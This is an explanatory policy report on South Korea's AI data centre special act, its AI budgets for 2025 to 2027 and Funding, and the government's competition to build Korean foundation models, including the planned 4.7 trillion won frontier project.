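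Software support may matter as much as the number of chips. From 2025 to 2030, a state programme worth 403.1 billion won is funding technology for running large systems on Korean AI chips. The Strategy Council's new task force will also test combinations of Korean models and NPUs. If the tests show that a ministry's chatbot runs as well on an NPU as on a GPU and costs less, other public bodies will have a practical reason to switch.

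Small regional data centres are a promising place to start using neural processing units (NPUs). They mostly need to run models for local hospitals and factories, which suits these chips, and they use less power than the giant sites that train new models. The science ministry has until the end of 2026 to plan how to spread the small centres.

### What holds construction back

The master plan lists the main obstacles to building data centres: uncertain supplies of power and land, long construction times, permits, and opposition from residents. Power is probably the hardest to fix, because a data centre can be built in two or three years, while a high-voltage transmission line may take a decade.

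Large electricity users, generally those that need 10 megawatts (MW) or more, must pass a "power system impact assessment" before they can connect. This examines how the new demand would affect the grid. The legal review period is 150 days, and preparing the application takes more time. The government already knew this was a problem in February 2025, when its plan promised the national center an assessment within 60 days.

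Data centres account for over 90% of the grid capacity that applicants are seeking, according to 전자신문's *[사설] AIDC특별법, 시행령 보강 필수다* (2026). Some of these applications are speculative, a problem that speakers raised at a government forum in September 2026, as 한 (2026) reports in *"모듈형·NPU도 고려해야"…정부, AIDC 특별법 세부기준 다듬는다*. A developer with no customers can apply for power in the hope of selling the site later, and a company that is ready to build then has to wait behind it.

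Location makes the shortage worse. Customers and engineers are concentrated around Seoul, but the grid there is crowded and much of the new renewable power is in the south-west. The government therefore wants data centres to move to the regions. 전자신문 reports that developers have started moving because they expect easier rules. However, Financial News (2026) found in April that large projects were still starting in greater Seoul too.

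Moving data centres away from the capital eases the load on the grid there, but it suits some uses better than others. A model can be trained hundreds of kilometres from its users, but a bank that needs an answer within milliseconds may prefer a site near its other systems. Operators everywhere also need technicians willing to live nearby.

The government's ambitions have grown much faster than the electricity grid. On 29 June 2026 it announced a strategy for 18.4 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, according to Shin & Kim. At full power, the new centres would need almost a fifth as much electricity as Korea's record peak demand in the summer of 2024, which was about 97 GW. Private companies would make most of the investment.

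Two new bodies are supposed to help. A task force of the ministries responsible for science, industry, climate, land and finance held its first meeting on 14 July and plans to meet monthly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 지원을 위한 범부처 종합 지원 TF 본격 가동* (2026). An alliance of government and industry followed on 29 July. These bodies can settle disputes about land or water, but they can't build power lines.

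### Why Article 25 wasn't enough

Article 25 gives the government a reason to support data centres but leaves the rules that delay them in place. A law on distributed energy requires the grid assessment, the Building Act requires building permits, and a third law requires reviews of energy use. Special provisions in other laws take precedence over the AI Basic Act, so the science minister couldn't use Article 25 to exempt a data centre from the grid assessment.

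The government first tried changing individual rules. In early 2025 it planned to allow data centres in port districts, require fewer lifts and artworks in them, and consider giving regional projects higher scores in the grid assessment. Each change involved a different ministry, and the grid assessment stayed in place.

Shin & Kim's *Special Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Industry* (2026) concludes that existing laws took too little account of how much power AI data centres use, and that slow permits had discouraged investment. The Assembly merged six bills, four from the governing party and two from the opposition, and passed the combined bill on 7 May 2026. The government promulgated it on 9 June.

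The new law provides the exemptions, but its definition of an AI data centre still depends on the AI Basic Act. The centre must be a facility under Article 25(1) of that Act and also meet standards for equipment and size.

The Strategy Council prefers amending existing laws to creating separate ones, but 김 reports that it still allows separate laws where speed matters to an industry, and that it gave AI data centres as the example.

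### What the data centre law would change

The law takes effect on 10 March 2027, so as of December 2026 developers must still follow the old rules. The science ministry published a draft decree on 20 November and is accepting comments until 30 December, with a public hearing on 9 December. The details below come from 박 (2026), *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, and the ministry may still change them.

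#### Which facilities qualify

An AI data centre must have enough AI chips, along with suitable power and cooling. The draft measures this by the power a facility's AI racks are designed to use. The facility qualifies if that figure is at least 250 kW and at least half of the total for all its computing equipment, or if it is at least 5 MW, regardless of its share of the total.

The lower power threshold is modest. A server with eight B200 GPUs uses about 14 kilowatts, so around 140 of these GPUs would reach it. An operator of efficient NPUs would need more chips, which works slightly against the government's aim of promoting NPUs. Counting computing capacity as well as power would avoid this but would be harder to check.

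The building must also be designed to use at most 50 watts for cooling and everything else for every 100 watts of computing equipment. Companies that rent out space for other firms' AI servers can qualify too.

#### Power and permits

Outside the Seoul area, new, expanded or converted AI data centres of up to 50 MW would no longer need the grid assessment. Allowing for cooling, 50 MW could power roughly 18,000 B200s, more than the state had bought by June 2026.

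Data centres exempt from the study still need electricity. If ten 50 MW centres were built in the same district, the grid would have to carry 500 MW that nobody had assessed as a whole. The ministry will also have to watch for developers who divide one large project into several small ones. To deter speculators, the draft requires developers to set a construction date within a year of registering a project, but they could easily promise a date they don't keep. The ministry is considering further legislation.

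Larger projects would still need an assessment, but those on the government's list of major projects would be assessed first. In special zones, developers could skip the non-engineering parts of the assessment.

The law also lets developers submit one application for several permits. The science ministry would have seven days to send it to the other agencies, which would have ten days to check the documents. After a review of up to 30 days, the ministry would take the application to the Strategy Council for approval. The agencies would begin the formal permit procedures only after that approval. If an agency hasn't refused a permit by the end of its legal review period, the permit counts as granted.

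This last rule puts pressure on slow officials, although an agency short of time might refuse an application just to avoid approving it by default. The Council could be a bigger obstacle, because it seldom meets in full. Unless it meets more often or leaves these decisions to a smaller group, a developer could get through the first 47 days on schedule and then wait months for a vote.

Developers will also be able to buy renewable electricity directly from producers. The Assembly considered letting them buy power from liquefied natural gas the same way, which is available at night and in calm weather, but dropped the provision over concerns about the national grid. A data centre that relies on solar power will still need the grid or large batteries at night.

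Other changes reflect that data centres contain many machines and few people. The required number of parking spaces would fall by at least 20%, for example, and local governments could reduce it further. These savings are small compared with the cost of the chips, but ZDNet Korea reports that the industry expects the whole package to ease the burden of investing.

#### Special zones

Local governments will be able to apply for special zones once the law is in force. They have to show that the grid can take the extra load, where the money will come from and how residents will benefit. The science ministry then has 90 days to review the application, and the Council makes the final decision. In a zone, the state can help pay for power and water supplies, roads, energy storage, fast data connections and systems that reuse waste heat.

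A poor region with a good site could benefit most from this help, but it may find it hardest to prepare a convincing application. The ministry could offer advice before the first round so that the zones don't all go to places with experienced planning departments.

### Should residents have more say?

최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*, reports that Chae Hyun-il and nine other members of the governing Democratic Party have already proposed amending the law to require a new permit for large AI data centres, in addition to the ordinary building permit. A mayor or governor would have to publish the plans, hear from residents and consider the effects on homes and schools before deciding.

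The bill grew out of complaints in Yeongdeungpo, a crowded district of Seoul. According to Chae's office, part of the district has four data centres in operation and nine more on the way, some right next to schools. The office also argues that the current law allows the ministry to set standards for consulting residents but does not require it to. The ministry plans to issue guidelines in the first half of 2027.

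Companies object that another permit would slow the projects the law was meant to accelerate. They want any new procedure to have a clear size threshold, published criteria and a deadline. The bill leaves the threshold to a decree, so it might cover a very large data centre in an empty industrial zone and miss the smaller ones in Yeongdeungpo that prompted the bill.

The residents' complaint deserves an answer, because a data centre that would be harmless on its own can change a neighbourhood that already has twelve. But a permit based on size alone is a poor way to address this. A rule based on distance from homes and schools, or on the number of data centres already in a district, would work better. The Assembly could add this rule to the single application, with the same deadlines as the other permits, and it would barely affect developers in Haenam.

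## Where the money comes from

Article 37 of the AI Basic Act requires the state to find ways to secure steady funding for the master plan and the Act's other policies. National and local governments must also encourage private investment in AI and try to spend public money efficiently.

The sums depend on the yearly budget, because the article doesn't set an amount, create a fund or reserve a share of any tax. A government that published a funding strategy and then halved its AI budget might still comply with the article. The 2027 budget gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won (about 7 billion US dollars) for AI.

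### How an article becomes spending

When the master plan assigns a task to a ministry, that ministry has to include the cost in its budget request. The Ministry of Planning and Budget weighs the requests against each other and compiles a single budget bill.

Research money goes through an extra step, in which an office in the science ministry first divides most of it among the ministries. The office handled 33.8 trillion of the 39.5 trillion won proposed for research in 2027 (정, 2026, *내년 정부 R&D 예산 39조5000억, 올해보다 11.2%↑*). The science ministry therefore competes for research money that it also helps distribute.

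The 2027 budget then took a little over three months to get from political agreement to a final vote:

- On 25 August the governing party and the government agreed on five priorities. AI came first on the list, together with three "megaprojects" in chips, physical AI and AI data centres, as 정 (2026) reports in *당정, 내년 800조원대 슈퍼예산…“3대 메가·AI 집중 투자”*.
- On 1 September the Cabinet approved the bill.
- On 2 November President Lee presented it to the Assembly, according to 이 (2026), in *이재명표 821조 예산···AI·민생·안보에 집중 투자*.
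- On 2 December the Assembly passed it by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*.

The National Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won from the budget bill and added 10.3 trillion, bringing total spending to 825 trillion. It kept the science ministry's AI budget at the proposed 9.4 trillion won, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

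Some projects are left out of the budget bill before it reaches the Assembly. Electronic Times reported in November that the bill omitted 3 billion won for a national research centre on AI in education. These projects are hard to restore because the Assembly can't add spending without the government's consent.

The vote allows ministries to spend the money from January, but they still have to sign contracts and pay suppliers. The vote also covers only one year. In preparing the 2027 bill, the government abolished more than 2,100 programmes, over a tenth of the total, according to *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* (김, 2026). An AI programme in the master plan could lose its funding in the same way before the plan ends in 2028.

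### The AI budget from 2025 to 2027

According to ITIF, the government-wide AI budget was 3.3 trillion won in 2025, and the government proposed 10.1 trillion won for 2026. 윤 still cited the 10.1 trillion figure in June 2026, six months after the Assembly voted on the 2026 budget, so the final amount was probably close to it.

The 9.4 trillion won figure for 2027 covers only the science ministry, so it does not show a cut in overall AI spending. 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* that this is 57% of the AI spending proposed for the whole government, which puts the total at about 16.5 trillion won.

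| Year | Whole government | Science ministry alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 trillion won | – |
| 2026 | 10.1 trillion (proposed) | About 5.1 trillion |
| 2027 | About 16.5 trillion (proposed) | 9.4 trillion (approved) |

By these figures, government-wide AI spending will grow by about 64% in 2027, compared with 84% for the science ministry.

The size of the 2026 increase is less certain, because the 3.3 trillion won figure for 2025 may not include the 1.46 trillion won supplementary budget for GPUs. If it doesn't, AI spending roughly doubled in 2026 instead of tripling.

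President Lee told the Assembly in November 2025 that 7.5 trillion of the 10.1 trillion for 2026 would go to skilled people and infrastructure. The other 2.6 trillion was for bringing AI into industry, daily life and public services. The science ministry divided its 2027 proposal differently:

| Purpose | Trillion won | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models and technology | 5.59 | GPUs, training data, AI agents, cybersecurity |
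| Services and use | 1.86 | Chatbots and agents for the public |
| "Inclusive AI society" | 1.17 | AI-focused universities, an international AI hub |
| Three megaprojects | 0.80 | Data centre technology, physical AI models, new chips |

The largest purchase is 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs for 3.85 trillion won, or 41% of the ministry's AI budget. Much of the money for Korean AI will therefore go to a foreign supplier, although Korean companies make some of the memory in Nvidia's products. The GPUs account for most of the 4.7 trillion won planned for a new model. Some reports give 4.6 trillion, probably because reporters rounded down the items' total of 4.675 trillion.

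The ministry also plans to spend 250 billion won on "AI for All", a free service based on Korean models. Three groups of companies, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, will provide it. The ministry expects the money to cover ten million daily users, or 25,000 won (about 19 dollars) per user for the year. A subsidy of 10,000 won a month for individual subscriptions would cost almost five times as much per person.

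### What counts as AI spending

The ministry's AI total includes university programmes and research on advanced chips as well as AI models. Officials publish other totals that overlap with it. For example, the final 2027 research budget of 39.4 trillion won includes 4 trillion for AI, according to *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026).

The three megaprojects receive 0.8 trillion won in the science ministry's AI budget and 5.8 trillion in the September proposal for research across all ministries. Both figures are correct, but adding them would probably count some projects twice.

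It is unclear whether the government counted the same programmes in all three years. Ministries have a reason to describe existing work as AI when AI is a national priority. Chae Hyo-geun, vice chair of an association of Korean IT service companies, has suggested linking existing smart factory and automation programmes to the use of AI. This could help small manufacturers, but it could also raise the AI total without adding money. The government could settle this by publishing a list of the programmes it counts each year.

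### A budget built on chip sales

The government can afford such a large increase because a semiconductor boom has raised its tax revenue. In its September proposal, it projected that national debt would fall from 51.6% to 48.3% of GDP despite record spending (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips to break low-growth cycle*).

The new Future Fund receives tax revenue above the trend of the past ten years, which the government put at 162.3 trillion won for 2027. The government wanted to spend 45.4 trillion won of this on AI and other advanced industries, young people, the regions and education, according to 김's *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은* (2026).

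The main opposition party, the People Power Party, wanted to repay debt instead. Under the final compromise, the fund will spend 39 trillion won in 2027. The government can adjust the fund's spending by up to 20% without the Assembly's approval, down from the 30% it first proposed (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). The 39 trillion won isn't all for AI, and some of it may pay for projects already in the AI budget.

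Chip sales are an unreliable source of revenue because they rise and fall sharply. They also depend heavily on foreign technology companies that buy Korean memory for their AI data centres. If those companies cut their investment, Korea could lose tax revenue just as its own AI projects needed more support.

The government also wants to use the fund to support the budget when tax revenue falls. This would help provide the steady financing that Article 37 calls for, but only if enough money remains in the fund after the good years.

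### Loans, tax relief and company pledges

In 2025, the government announced the National Growth Fund, which is separate from the Future Fund. It planned to provide 150 trillion won over five years, about half from state-backed bonds and half from private money. About 30 trillion won of that was for AI, an average of about 6 trillion a year.

These figures are targets for loans and investments rather than money already paid out. Unlike a research grant, a loan from the fund has to be repaid, so the state loses the full amount only if the borrower fails and the fund recovers nothing. Loans therefore suit a data centre with paying customers better than a university laboratory.

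Tax relief doesn't appear in the AI budget because the state gives up revenue rather than spending it. In February 2025 the Assembly added AI to the "national strategic technologies" that qualify for the most generous tax credits. Large companies can deduct 30 to 40% of qualifying research costs from their tax bill, and small ones 40 to 50%. The credit for qualifying facilities is 15% for large companies and 25% for small ones.

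A profitable conglomerate that spends 100 billion won on qualifying research could therefore save at least 30 billion won in tax. A startup gets a higher rate but can't benefit until it makes a profit. This delay partly offsets the priority that Article 17 gives small firms.

Private pledges are much larger than the state's AI budget. In November 2025 Samsung said it would invest 450 trillion won in Korea over five years, including large sums for chip plants. That averages 90 trillion won a year, more than five times the government's AI budget for 2027. But Samsung can change its plans if the market weakens, and it would probably have built some of the plants without any AI policy.

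The state's AI budget is also small next to the spending of the largest American companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about 91 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, more than seven times the 16.5 trillion won (about 12 billion dollars) that the Korean government planned for AI in 2027. The comparison is rough, since Alphabet's figure includes investment unrelated to AI and Korea's includes education and services. Still, Korea can't expect to catch up through public spending alone, so the government's choice of projects matters a great deal.

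### Who decided on the largest project?

The new model is the ministry's most expensive AI project. A week after the Cabinet approved the budget, an official said the exact details were still undecided, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The ministry planned to set up a separate fund for the project.

At the Assembly's annual audit of the ministry on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha, a People Power Party lawmaker, asked Bae Kyung-hoon who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won in frontier AI and demanded the records of the meetings. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the president's office. He said the project was still at the stage of developing ideas and some minutes were not ready, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. When Park asked for the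 records again, Bae said he would have to consult the other ministries and the president's office.

Park's question was reasonable. A minister can propose a project before every detail is ready, but the Assembly needs to know which alternatives the government considered and why it chose this amount. Eight weeks later, the Assembly approved the budget with the project's funding intact.

The government has also shortened its review of large research projects. It abolished the feasibility study, which had existed for 18 years, and says the process from proposal to budget allocation now takes five months instead of two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Laying the Groundwork*. A two-year wait could easily make an AI project obsolete before it began. But a faster review leaves less time to find mistakes, so officials need to record their reasons more carefully.

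Experts who spoke to 김 after the December vote were more concerned about how the government would spend the money than about the total. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer science professor at Keimyung University, wants the government to buy Korean AI services instead of developing its own public chatbots. Ko also wants it to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for small firms and universities. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI company ThinkforBL, fears that pressure for quick results could concentrate the money in large companies and institutes.

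Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of 42Maru, wants the government to judge the budget by how many companies grow through AI and how much economic value they create. Kim's company sells AI to public bodies and would benefit from more government purchases, but his test is better than measuring the amount spent. Applying it will take several years, and the government would also have to show that its support caused the growth. By the end of 2027, though, the government could report how much of the 9.4 trillion won it had paid out and to whom.

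## The project to build Korean foundation models

The independent model project is the government programme aimed most directly at the top-three goal. The science ministry launched it in June 2025 to help Korean companies build their own foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The models were supposed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Five teams started, three remain, and the ministry plans to narrow them to two in February 2027. The ministry has also decided the project isn't enough and wants to put about 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion US dollars) into a separate attempt at a more powerful model.

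### How the competition works

The five original teams were led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the startup Upstage, and NC AI, which grew out of a games company. The ministry evaluates their models about every six months and drops the weakest, which frees GPUs for the others.

Teams receive computing power, training data and, on request, help with the cost of recruiting researchers from abroad. Computing power is worth by far the most. In the second half of 2026, each of the three remaining teams has about 1,000 GPUs, which would cost around 40 billion won to rent for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The government spent 15 billion won on data in the first stage, or 3 billion per team.

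Eliminating teams in stages lets the ministry see results before it commits most of its resources. But it also spreads GPUs thinly at the start, a criticism 서 reported in September. When three teams have 1,000 GPUs each, none of them can train a model on all 3,000.

### What counts as a Korean model?

The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI because its score was too low and Naver Cloud because its model broke the ministry's rule on independence. LG AI Research led in all three parts: benchmark tests, expert review and user ratings.

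Naver's model used an encoder to turn images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver had taken the encoder and its trained weights (learned parameters) from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry let teams use published designs and open-source software, but they had to train the weights themselves from scratch.

Naver defended the encoder as an engineering choice, saying that the component was proven and compatible with other systems and that the company had built the core of the model itself. Developers worldwide reuse open components in this way, so the rule made Korean teams use scarce GPU time to train components that were already openly available.

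The ministry's rule against borrowed weights was defensible because the project was a test of ability as well as a way to get a model. A developer that borrows weights doesn't show that Korean engineers can build every part of a model and improve it later. The rule is less useful as protection against a foreign supplier cutting Korea off. A downloaded encoder is already fairly safe from that, because Alibaba can't take back a copy that Naver has. The competition also lost one of the country's most experienced developers because of the rule.

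Like Naver, Upstage came under suspicion when the head of another Korean AI company accused it of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Upstage responded by showing its training records in public and stayed in the competition.

The ministry then held an extra call and added Motif Technologies, a developer with a small research staff (정, 2026, *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*). That brought the field back to four.

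### The second evaluation

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance to the third stage and that Motif would not. Two days later it published more detail. The scores below come from *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Highest score | Average of four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
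| NIA's own tests | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Outside experts | 35 | LG AI Research, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| Professional users | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| Members of the public | 10 | LG AI Research, 7.6 | 7.03 |

The Artificial Analysis index combines results from several difficult tests and covers models worldwide. NIA, the agency behind AI Hub, tested mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. Ten experts from industry, universities and research institutes judged each team's technology, results and likely contribution to the economy, and checked that its model met the minimum standard for independence. After complaints about the first evaluation, the ministry had raised the points for independence and practical usefulness from 10 to 15. The 49 professional users were heads of AI startups.

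Upstage advanced without the highest score in any of the five parts, while Motif was eliminated despite having the best score on the international index. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif's model had rated lower than the others on usability. He would not say whether he meant the experts' scores, the professional users' scores or both, because publishing such details might hurt the company. He said the public's ratings had not affected the outcome, so the 49 executives and ten experts probably decided it.

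The margins were small. First and fourth place were 4 points apart on the benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert scores and 5 in the user scores. NIA's tests barely separated the teams, since even the winner was only a third of a point above the average. The Artificial Analysis index separated them much more clearly, with Motif well ahead.

Some critics suspected that a team had tuned its model to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting to the tests, so the complaint didn't count against any team.

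Rewarding usability is reasonable if the government wants ministries and factories to use these models. It fits less well with the project's stated target of performance relative to the world's best, and by that standard the ministry dropped its strongest team. Bae himself said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to Nam. In early October the ministry was still discussing the criteria for the third evaluation with the companies.

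### How close are the models to the leaders?

이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* notes that Motif's Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any Korean model at the time. The ministry seems to have converted index scores directly into points, since 11.9 out of 25 is just under 48%. If so, the three teams that survived averaged only about 35 on the index.

A score of 47 would meet the 95% target only if the best model in the world scored no more than about 49. According to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, the ministry said that Motif had come close to the biggest technology companies on some hard coding and AI agent tests. But a strong result on selected tests is easier to achieve than a strong average. The leading companies have also kept improving their models. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new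 Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All three are newer than the models in Korea's August evaluation.

The three surviving companies released the weights of their first-stage models, so other developers can download and adapt them. Upstage's Solar Open had about 100 billion parameters, LG's K-EXAONE 236 billion and SK Telecom's A.X K1 519 billion. LG beat SK Telecom in every part of the first evaluation, although SK Telecom's model was more than twice as large.

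Artificial Analysis has called Korea a "clear third" among countries, and Bae welcomed this while saying that third place was no reason to be satisfied. According to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*, he also said that the project should create an ecosystem in which several companies compete, and that it was never meant to produce a single national champion. There is some evidence of such an ecosystem, since Trillion Labs and the telecoms company KT are developing models outside the project, and Motif became competitive although it joined late. But having several good models does not mean that any of them can compete with the leaders, and in 2026 the government decided that it also wanted one that could.

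### The 4.7 trillion won plan

Officials date the change of mind to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. Ryu said the government and Korean companies agreed that global competition had entered a completely different phase since then (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). On 29 May Bae told journalists that Korea should now take on "frontier" models, the most capable in the world. The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha later said that a draft budget for the project had gone to the budget authorities the same day.

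The plan became public in September, and on 2 October Ryu explained how it would fit with the existing competition.

| | Independent model project | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2025 | Planned for March 2027 |
| Participants | Three teams, two from February 2027 | Not yet chosen |
| GPUs | About 1,000 per team | 10,000 |
| Form of support | GPUs and data | State investment in return for shares |
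| Aim | First 95% of the leaders' performance, now mainly use in industry | A model at the level of China's best open ones |

Most of the money is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, which cost 385 million won each, more than three times the average price of the 13,000 GPUs the state had bought by June 2026. Another 800 billion won is for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data. Only 25 billion won, about half a percent of the budget, is for a programme supporting skilled people. Kim Kee-eung, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), told 김 that catching up matters, but that the government should also give attention to young researchers and students who are preparing for the future. Kim's concern seems justified given the budget, although the companies will presumably pay their engineers from private investment.

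#### What would count as success?

The target has become more modest since the plan appeared. In September, officials spoke of a model on a par with the global frontier, according to The Korea Herald. In October, Electronic Times reported that the aim was to surpass the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies but said that Korea could aim for a model comparable to China's best, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

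Ryu's version is the most believable, and it fits the goal of ranking third. But China's best models in late 2027 will be better than those of October 2026. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, raised this problem in Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. He pointed out that the first project was also supposed to produce a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different from today's. He wants the government to state what it is trying to achieve and how long that should take.

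The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was harsher, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the government designed the first project, so it lacked a strategy. This criticism is hard to rebut, because a target of 95% of the leaders' performance makes sense only if its designers expected the leaders to improve.

#### Why the ministry changed the method

Bae first considered giving the frontier project to the two winners of the existing competition. He told the Assembly on 23 October that this would have raised a company's support from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 and could have looked like favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new open call and to invest in return for shares instead of giving grants, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

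With shares, the public can earn something back if the project succeeds. But the state-run Korea Development Bank has to review the investment as a financial decision, while Ryu describes the model as a strategic asset for national security. These purposes could easily conflict, because a model built for cyber defence might greatly benefit the country without making a profit.

The project also depends on private money. At the same hearing, Park put the total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies. He worried that a company with that much capital could have a monopoly and that the government might press businesses to invest. Bae replied that the ministry had not yet decided whether to set up a special company.

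Park's concern about pressure is reasonable, since large Korean companies depend on the state for permits, electricity and tax relief. A simple protection would be to let the project shrink if investors stayed away. This would also test the project usefully, because companies that are free to invest and choose not to may know something about its chances that the ministry doesn't.

#### A tight timetable

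The ministry planned to invite bids as soon as the Assembly passed the budget, choose the winner in February 2027 at the earliest and start work in March. Single companies, consortia and specially created companies can all apply, and startups and universities may take part, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, which allowed the ministry to invite bids.

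Two months is a short time to judge bids for the largest AI project the Korean state has attempted. The third evaluation of the existing project ends in the same month, so LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage may have to decide whether to bid, and with whom, before they know which of them has won it.

The winners' reward is also uncertain. They were supposed to get 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027. Nam reports that this offer stands and that each winner can choose between joining the frontier project and adapting its model for particular industries. But in the interview with 안, Ryu said he was still considering whether to support them in the same way and whether to give them some advantage in the new call. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still couldn't tell what they would gain.

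Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the older project should continue. If the frontier project works, he told The Korea Times, companies and public bodies will probably use its model instead. Bae disagrees, because not every factory needs the largest model, and a smaller one can be cheaper, faster and easier to secure. Bae is probably right about factories, but a frontier developer can also make small versions of its own model, so the two winners will have to offer more than a smaller model, such as close knowledge of a particular industry.

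### Does Korea need its own models?

The best argument for national models is that the US can restrict access to its own. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Ha Jung-woo, the Strategy Council's vice chair, cited the case of one of the two, Mythos 5, at his first press conference. He said such controls could return at any time and countries without access to the best models could fall behind (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

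The models were unavailable for less than three weeks, but a company that had built its products on them could not have known in June that the ban would be so short. A longer one would do much more damage, and Korea would have no time to build a replacement after the ban began.

Still, the episode supports a narrower conclusion than Ha's. Korea could protect itself against a sudden cut-off by keeping copies of the best open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are on Korean computers. If the frontier project only matches China's open models, it will give Korea roughly what it could already download. The added benefits would be protection if Chinese companies stop publishing their models, and engineers who can build the next one. The project will also run on 10,000 American-designed GPUs. The US government could restrict those too if it wanted to keep advanced AI from Korea, although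 Korea would keep the ones it had already received.

Security is a better reason to avoid relying on Chinese models. The ministry wants to use Korean models in chip manufacturing, on government networks and in reviews of research budgets, according to The Asia Business Daily. These uses involve secrets that a ministry might not want to send to a foreign company's servers. Running an open model on a closed network would solve that problem, but the model could still have hidden weaknesses from its training. Officials can at least ask who trained a Korean model and on what data.

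Language is a weaker reason to build Korean foundation models than it used to be, since the leading foreign models also work in Korean. Local knowledge is a stronger reason. A model that helps officials with Korean law or welfare rules needs good data on those subjects, and foreign developers have less incentive to collect it. But a Korean company could add this knowledge to an existing open model for far less than 4.7 trillion won.

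Ahn Cheol-soo, a member of the People Power Party who sponsored some of the bills behind the AI Basic Act, argued in an interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026) that Korea is too far behind the United States and China in talent and capital to compete with them directly. He said Korea should keep its basic skills but use open and foreign models to build specialised services in manufacturing, health care and robotics, where it already has strengths. He also proposed training AI on Korea's historical records to create new cultural products.

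Ahn compares this to the personal computer. Korea didn't develop its own version of DOS or Windows, but Korean companies built successful products on top of them, including the Hangul word processor, the Naver search engine and V3, the antivirus program Ahn wrote. The comparison fits most of the economy. A hospital benefits from a tool that reads scans accurately, whoever trained the underlying model. The comparison is weaker on access, because the US government never made Microsoft withdraw Windows from Korean offices.

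Ahn accepts that Korea should keep core AI skills, and the government has turned the older project towards the kind of industrial uses he favours. They still disagree about whether the country also needs to spend trillions of won on a general-purpose model. That depends mainly on how likely a long cut-off is, how much better a Korean model would be than the open ones available at the time, and what else the money could do. The ministry has said a lot about the risk of a cut-off but very little about the other two questions.

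The government could make its plan cheaper by releasing the money in steps. It could buy some of the GPUs, compare an early model with the best open ones, and continue only if the gap was closing. The existing project already works this way, and its evaluations, though flawed, gave the public some idea of what it was getting.

### Which law and which budget?

The ministry launched the independent model project as part of its ordinary work on research and industry, not under the AI Basic Act, which took effect seven months later. It runs the project with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency. The supplementary budget that paid for many of the teams' GPUs also came before the Act took effect.

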